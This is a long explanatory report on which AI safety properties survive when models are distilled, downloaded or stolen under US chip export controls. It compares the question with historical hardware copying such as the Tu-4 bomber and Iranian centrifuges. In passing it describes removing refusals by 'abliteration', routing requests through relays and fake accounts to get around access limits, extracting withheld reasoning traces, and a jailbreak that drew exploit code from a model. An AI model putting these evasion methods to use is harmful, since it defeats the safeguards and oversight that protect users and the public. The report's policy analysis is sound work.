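# Which safety properties survive when AI models are copied under export controls

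## Background: ways of copying a model, and the controls that encourage it

Copying an AI model means using someone else's finished model to build one's own, which costs much less than starting from nothing. Companies all over the world do this, often with permission. Copying especially appeals to laboratories that can't get the best computer chips because of US export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. It is unclear how much the controls themselves drive the copying.

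Suppose a laboratory in that position collects a million questions on programming and mathematics, sends them to an American company's model, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The American model declines to help with cyberattacks. The company that hosts it also runs software that screens the traffic for dangerous requests, and before release it paid outsiders to look for ways around both the refusals and the screening. After the training, the laboratory's model is better at programming, but it is far from obvious whether it also declines to help with cyberattacks. Nobody screens its traffic unless the laboratory sets up its own screening, and the outsiders tested only the American model.

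### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it uses these weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of words of books, web pages and code, and repeatedly adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This reduces the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Pretraining a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a shortage of chips makes it harder.

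After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for nerve-agent instructions. Developers then train it further with methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning uses the same calculations as pretraining, but on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand exemplary conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them (for example, by predicting what human raters would prefer or by checking whether a program runs), and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

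Refusal, which means declining a request the model judges harmful, comes mostly from these later stages. So do many broader dispositions, which are general tendencies in a model's choices, such as avoiding harm even when that means doing its task less well. Both are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of French and chemistry, not in a separate file, and any later training can shift them.

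### Three routes to a copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers much as it earlier learned to predict the text of web pages. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls the technique standard and says the dispute is over whether its use is authorized. American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of "illicit distillation", the accusers' term for distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or access restrictions.

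SCSP also describes how developers get around geographic restrictions. A developer sends its questions to a "transfer station", a relay that hides where they come from and passes them to the American provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The answers return through the relay and become training data. Many relay customers may only want to use the model, so the existence of a relay does not prove distillation. At the launch price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), $50 per million tokens of output, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a modest $100,000.

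The distiller chooses the questions and receives text from the model, but never sees its weights. The text sometimes includes the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. A refusal enters the training data only if someone asks a question the model refuses, and a laboratory that wants a model better at programming has little reason to ask such questions.

The second route starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The copier receives every parameter, along with whatever refusals and dispositions the original training left in them, and can then fine-tune the model. The original developer cannot recall or repair a downloaded copy, or prevent others from removing its refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*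 (2026) that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards. One method is "abliteration", which alters the weights to delete refusal behaviour.

A copier can also steal weights that the owner meant to keep private, by breaking into the owner's servers or getting help from an insider. The thief gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads open weights, and the model still has its trained refusals. The thief doesn't get the training data or the know-how that produced the model, so it can run and fine-tune the model but may struggle to build a successor. Downloaders of open weights usually lack the training data too, but publishers often give them a technical report and instructions for running the model.

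### Where safety sits

Two products from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, show the different protections separately. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave the two versions different names for that reason.

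Some safety properties are stored in the weights, including dispositions and model-level safeguards such as a trained habit of refusing. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 deceived or went along with misuse and found a low rate. It inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share the same underlying model, an inference that works only for properties of the weights.

Other safeguards are part of the host's systems. These system-level safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor traffic and intervene when a request looks dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests,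 and hosts can ban accounts. Someone who copies the weights gets none of these safeguards. A distiller sees only their effect, which is that some answers come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

The rest lies in the developer's working practice, including testing, incident reports and decisions about release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this class only to selected defenders, because it did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough for the public. Before the June launch, it invited attacks on its new safeguards. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model answer a wide range of harmful requests it would normally refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. A laboratory that copies the model cannot copy this work. It can read the published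 results, but they describe the original model in its original setting.

The distinction affects how to read test results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so its safeguard tests measured only the weights. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on. The results fairly reflect what each kind of user encounters, but they compare weights alone with a complete service. CAISI cautions that Z.ai's hosted version might score differently.

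### US controls on AI chips since 2022

The Commerce Department issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, in a rule on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, revised the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau tightened the controls further in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that other countries make with American technology.

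US policy has changed direction since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule would have set up tiered worldwide licensing for chips and added controls on the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and on 15 January 2026 it relaxed the policy on China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Among other conditions, China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers do, and an independent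 laboratory in the United States must test the shipments.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, but the government has again tightened its controls on this. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 570 chips at the January policy's performance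 limit would reach it. The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as of 6 November 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. These figures cover only one site and exclude any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The supply of chips is a better guide to the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, as its Chinese rival Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

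The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Copying might explain part of why this gap is smaller, and so might good engineering. SCSP, which argues against Chinese distillation, concedes that the two explanations cannot be distinguished using benchmark scores.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

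For eighteen days in the summer of 2026 the US government controlled access to models as well as chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June, three days after the launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so its content has to come from quotations and from Anthropic. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to "submit an application for an individually-validated license" before it exported or transferred either model anywhere in the world, or to a foreigner in any country. The order also covered "deemed" exports, meaning the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's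 own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, but the quoted sentence imposes a licence requirement. Without a licence, Anthropic still had to suspend that access. Because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

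The dispute was about a jailbreak, not copying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its own tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of Congress, from both parties, also asked whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

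Lawyers found the order novel. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department relied on both its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

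The order ended in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reproduces his post. In the meantime, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could give every user the new protection at once by changing the software around the model. The publisher of a downloaded model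 cannot do this, because copies of the weights on other people's servers would stay unchanged.

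## What copied hardware kept and lost: bombers, computers, centrifuges and rail signals

Engineers copied foreign machines under export restrictions and secrecy rules decades before anyone copied an AI model. Most of the surviving evidence is about reliability (how often a machine works as intended), and much less is about safety (whether it hurts anyone). An aircraft engine fire is a failure of both, but an office computer can break down every week without endangering anybody.

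### The Tu-4 bomber

During the Second World War the Soviet Union asked for the B-29, the most advanced American bomber, under Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied America's allies, but the United States provided none. In July 1944 a damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Three more soon reached Soviet territory, though one crashed. The Soviet Union eventually released the crews but kept the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) recounts how Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the bomber down to the smallest detail within two years.

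Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept a third as a reference. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, they measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes contributed. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

Soviet engineers could not copy every part exactly because their mills could not roll aluminium to American dimensions. They worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a metric sheet that was slightly thicker or thinner, yet still kept the aircraft within one percent of its intended weight. They also reproduced the B-29's pressurised crew compartments and its remote-control gun system, which was needed because large gun openings would have made it impossible to keep the cabin pressurised.

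The Tu-4 also had some of the B-29's faults. The United States had rushed the B-29 into combat before it was fully developed, and its engines often caught fire. Tupolev used a Soviet engine instead, the ASh-73TK, but it also had fires in its induction system, the passages that feed it air and fuel. Its design was partly American. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the ASh-73TK kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. This shared ancestry may explain the fires, though a new 2,300-horsepower engine might have had similar trouble anyway. The director of the Tupolev Museum told an audience in Washington that Soviet engineers eventually solved the overheating.

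Other faults began in the factories. In service, the Tu-4 had frequent propeller failures and chronic landing gear failures, which Kaiserslautern American's *Soviet Bull* attributes mostly to poor quality control that later improved. Tupolev's engineers could learn how a B-29's parts fitted together by dismantling one, but not how Boeing's inspectors had decided which parts to reject.

Stalin's order also gave engineers little reason to correct weaknesses in the American design. Some suppliers pressed Tupolev to accept their own products, but he refused. A change in one part could force changes in many others. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that Tupolev, who had already been imprisoned for years, knew the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria might treat any change as treason. The authorities later permitted a few changes. These accounts describe faults but not accident rates, so they don't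 show whether the Tu-4 was more dangerous to its crews than the B-29.

### The ES EVM computers

The next large Soviet copying project was based on a civilian product, IBM's System/360. IBM announced it in 1964 as a family of computers of different speeds that could all run the same programs, which is what Soviet planners wanted for their factories and ministries. The Soviet bloc's version was the ES EVM, or Ryad. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, notes that the official history dates the decision to build it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European states signed an agreement, although a senior Soviet official had leaked the plan about five years earlier.

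*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes these computers as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. The designers reproduced IBM's architecture, the rules that programs rely on, but the circuits were largely their own. Their software stayed closer to the original. Soviet programmers often had to take IBM's code apart and adapt it themselves because of restrictions from CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc.

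CIA analysts thought it sensible for the Soviet bloc to follow IBM's designs. These were proven and easy to service, so following them avoided many of the risks of developing a new series of computers and sometimes saved time and labour.

The machines were less dependable than the design. According to Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, the chemical industry could not maintain a steady supply of the special plastics that sealed the chips in their cases, so the chips had very low reliability and many failed in cabinets with artificial ventilation. The builders planned the computers for both military and civilian users and, according to Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, used manufacturing methods that the military industry had developed for high reliability, but these methods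 could not make up for the problems with the plastic.

The copying has no documented effect on safety. A computer that often stops is a nuisance, and whether it is also dangerous depends on what it controls.

### Centrifuges from Urenco to Natanz

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving slightly more of the lighter, fissile uranium-235 near the centre. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, in Physics Today, explains that connecting machines in series raises enrichment, and connecting them in parallel lets the plant process more gas.

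In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British-German-Dutch company, and took them to Pakistan. He later secretly passed designs and components to Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. His network also supplied Iran with several hundred complete centrifuges in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Iran therefore had both drawings and finished machines, whereas Tupolev had only the aircraft.

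Iran still needed years to get thousands of its version, the IR-1, running. Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* reports an annual failure rate often above 20 percent, while PBS (2011) gave about 10 percent. In a cascade of 164 machines, the size Iran started with in 2006, one machine breaks about every 22 days at a 10 percent rate and about every 11 days at 20 percent.

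Part of the problem was a known weakness in the Dutch design that Khan had stolen. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) traced the IR-1 through Pakistan's P1 to that design, which had also suffered excessive breakage, and judged that Iran had not overcome the design's problems. It calculated that Iran was using 5,860 machines to produce an amount of enriched uranium that would have taken about 4,820 the year before.

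Sabotage makes the figures harder to interpret. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, roughly half the IR-1s that the same institute estimated had broken there since 2007. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought this was more than ordinary breakage and examined whether the Stuxnet computer worm was responsible. Counting those machines as normal failures may therefore make the copied design look less reliable than it was.

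Iran did get better at building centrifuges. *Iran's Centrifuges* (Shire and Albright, 2007) already described steady progress alongside the technical difficulties, and Iran later based two more advanced models on another Pakistani design, the P2. All these figures count broken or replaced machines. There is no documented effect on the safety of the plant's workers.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

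The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested why people who copy from drawings, or even from finished machines, still have so much to relearn. Their 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), is based on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and pass it on in a document or a computer file. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody could, so it usually passes from person to person or has to be created again.

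MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One designer tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working beside senior colleagues and needed about five years to become useful. Production depended on similar skills. Before bonding two metals, workers on one warhead had to remove all the oxide from the surface. Engineers tried several instruments for checking this, but none worked as well as a person watching for the metal to turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

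The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union at the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied a detailed diagram and description. The Soviet team still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but took five years. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

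The British also changed the bomb to make it safer. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that the weapon might accidentally become supercritical, the state in which a nuclear chain reaction grows, while the crew assembled it. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly altered the design of the central part of the bomb, and his team had to calculate how the new version would probably perform, using mechanical calculators. A further change the next year, which left a gap around the core to compress it harder, made the bomb more sensitive to flaws in the explosives. Firing trials did not reassure the team that its explosives were good enough until the summer of 1952. Penney's team could improve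 on the original's safety because it cared about the danger and could redo the physics, but the improvement required extra work and introduced new uncertainty.

The evidence for tacit knowledge has weaknesses, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The Soviet Union had to create a whole atomic industry, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States, so not all the delay came from missing know-how. The American designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgment, because it was an argument against a nuclear test ban. And the Soviet and British bombs both worked the first time. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents but deliberately tried a different design, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. Following a proven design seems to have reduced the risk of failure even when it saved no time, much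 as the CIA's analysts concluded about the ES EVM.

### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the Chinese city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. This case is centrally about safety, but it is the least certain example of copying in this section. China had built its high-speed network partly with foreign technology. A trackside signal assembly called the LKD2-T1 had failed. According to an official statement in Beijing Review (2011), a Beijing research institute had designed it, and the railway had used it since September 2009.

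Railway engineers normally design signals to be fail-safe, so that a fault turns the signal red and trains stop. At Wenzhou, according to Railway Gazette's summary of the official inquiry, a fuse in the LKD2-T1 failed during a thunderstorm, which appears to have knocked out the track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a section of line. The signal then showed green when it should have been red. A station technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed this one. A dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, knew about the reported faults and let the first train proceed with caution, and the second train hit it from behind.

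The inquiry's report of December 2011 attributed the crash to "serious design flaws" in the train control system, inadequate safety procedures and a poor response to the failure (Han, 2012). The government held 54 people responsible, including the former railway minister, whom it had already dismissed over corruption charges. The government was investigating its own railway and had reasons to be selective, but the report was unusually frank by Chinese standards and included recorded conversations between the drivers and the dispatcher. The layers of protection should have backed each other up. Soon after the crash, Tu (2011) pointed out in *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector* that the control system should in theory have made such a collision impossible.

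The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2011 that the Japanese company Hitachi had sold signalling components to Hollysys, a Chinese supplier, but withheld the technical blueprints for fear that Hollysys would copy them. If so, Hollysys was building safety equipment around parts it did not fully understand, which would have made it harder to predict how the whole system would behave in a fault. A restriction could plausibly make a product less safe in this way. But the inquiry did not attribute the crash to withheld know-how. Its findings concern the Chinese-designed LKD2-T1 and the people who approved and operated it.

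### Offering a rival the lock

The United States has also wanted a rival to have one of its safety devices. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in NATO countries. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would fit something similar, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, which made the information available to Soviet officials.

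Formal diplomacy remained equally general. In a 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to maintain and improve their arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use, but each could decide what that required. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush proposed talks on warhead security and on protecting command systems against unauthorised use.

The United States gave up little by sharing the idea of a lock, but sharing the design was riskier because a circuit diagram might help someone defeat the American locks. American engineers also could not have fitted locks to Soviet warheads without learning how those warheads worked, which the Soviet government had good reason to prevent. The Soviet Union developed its own coded locks, though it is unclear how much American hints helped.

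### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Model weights are much easier to copy than a bomber. A computer can duplicate the file exactly, so a downloader avoids the problems that metric aluminium, bad plastic and careless factories caused for people copying hardware. The copy includes the model's flaws as well as its refusals, much as the IR-1 centrifuge kept the weakness of the Dutch design it was based on.

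Copiers don't get the developer's testing and experience, and the bomb programmes suggest that this matters most when they change something. Penney's team recalculated the bomb's performance after altering the core, then waited for firing trials. Fine-tuning a model takes so much less work than redesigning a bomb that a laboratory can do it in an afternoon and skip the equivalent of the trials. The Wenzhou rail crash is a reason to examine the operator as well, since a company can receive a model with its refusals intact and have no plan for what to do if they fail.

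Distillation resembles the ES EVM more than the Tu-4, because the copier reproduces outward behaviour with different machinery inside. But the ES designers could also take IBM's software apart, while a distiller has only a sample of the teacher's answers, which is a serious disadvantage for safety. Tupolev's engineers could have copied a safety valve without understanding its purpose, because they had all the aircraft's parts in front of them. A distiller who asks the teacher only about programming is unlikely to see it refuse a request.

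In another respect, distillation might preserve more than a set of drawings does. The young weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi describe learned judgment from examples and their seniors' reactions, without a rulebook. A student model also learns from examples, so it could pick up tendencies that the teacher's developers never wrote down, including some the distiller neither wanted nor noticed. There is no good hardware precedent for this, and only experiments on teacher and student models can establish how often it happens.

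## The distillation disputes and their evidence

What a student model learns from its teacher depends on which questions the distiller asks. Almost everything publicly known about those questions comes from American companies and officials, who since January 2025 have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. The laboratories have not published their training data, which would settle much of the argument.

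### The accusations, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

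The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The White House made a similar accusation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. It claimed that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may look comparable on some benchmarks and cost much less (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of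 running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

The next dispute was about Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in mid-July and that did well at coding and reasoning. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

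On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than saying the companies had used it.

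Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It adds Xiaomi and SenseTime to the laboratories the agencies named and leaves out StepFun. It gives totals for five of the seven. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
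|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted DeepSeek's over two weeks and Moonshot's over three months. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with the 29 million in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

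### What the laboratories collected

The laboratories accessed Claude mostly through relays and fake accounts. Some also bought conversations that resellers had recorded, or forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

Anthropic says most of the campaigns targeted much the same skills: coding, data analysis, tool use (operating other software) and "agentic" work (carrying out a long task independently). Moonshot also wanted answers about images and operating a computer. Several laboratories wanted Claude's reasoning traces above all. Anthropic tries to withhold the full traces, but it says Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai found ways to get them. Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic says the results helped train three generations of Qwen models.

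None of these targets is a safety behaviour, and answers to ordinary programming questions rarely include refusals. A student model might learn more about safety from reasoning traces than from final answers. If Claude pauses during a coding task to consider whether a command would destroy a user's files, a student trained on the trace could learn to do the same, while the final answer might contain only a harmless command.

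The distillers also got less information from each answer than the word "distillation" originally implied. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. For each token, the student minimises −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. An API user usually sees only the text the teacher produced. Suppose Claude would refuse a borderline request one time in ten. A distiller who asks once will probably record a helpful answer and see no sign that Claude might have refused, whereas the full distribution would show some probability on the words that begin a refusal.

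DeepSeek used Claude as a teacher in two more unusual ways. It had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns to produce what Claude scores highly, even if it never sees an answer Claude wrote. Some of Claude's judgment could pass to the student through the grades, but whoever writes the criteria decides whether an answer loses points for causing harm. DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to avoid these topics, which Claude itself is willing to discuss.

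Customers' conversations cover far more than programming puzzles. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges, and that DeepSeek did much the same with selected users. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their sessions through Claude. One relayed request came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. In another, a user who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military wanted surveillance footage of one person analysed. Conversations like these should contain more refusals than coding tasks do, but a laboratory could easily filter the refusals out, and Anthropic does not report how many there were.

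In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In September it wrote, more firmly, that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is plainly true of system-level safeguards such as classifiers and account bans, but less obvious for refusals, which a student model can learn if they appear in its training data. Anthropic supported neither statement with test results from the accused companies' models.

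### Who can check the figures

An accusation of distillation combines the claims that a laboratory controlled the accounts, saved the answers, trained a model on them, and got a better model as a result. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who controlled the accounts. Anthropic used internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

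Anthropic also describes variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which would be unusual for any purpose except collecting data. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This would be weak evidence on its own, because ordinary programmers also switch to new models.

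It is harder for outsiders to establish what happened to the answers afterwards. Latent Space points out that it is generally hard to tell from API traffic whether a customer intends to train on the answers. The same coding request might come from a programmer, a company comparing models or someone distilling the model.

Anthropic's totals, even if accurate, count exchanges, not training examples. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Z.ai, most of which were used to clean up text Z.ai had already distilled. Some of Moonshot's traffic served customers who thought they were using Kimi. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own AI research, including the design of training environments.

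Anthropic has a reason to emphasise distillation, because it competes with all these companies and supports export controls. In February it argued that people who don't know about distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed. But it is also one of the few organisations that have the logs. SCSP shares Anthropic's concern but describes the figures as allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* reports on an investigation of more than 300 documents that also found distillation on an industrial scale. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread but does not verify Anthropic's counts.

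### The advisory's dates

The US agencies could have settled some of these doubts, since they can draw on intelligence as well as company logs. Their entry on DeepSeek lists twelve American models and nine skills but gives no number of requests. They say DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so anyone can compare the list with those dates.

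| American model on the list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" (if GPT-4o mini) | July 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | spring 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | no | yes |
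| "GPT-4 Nano" (if GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
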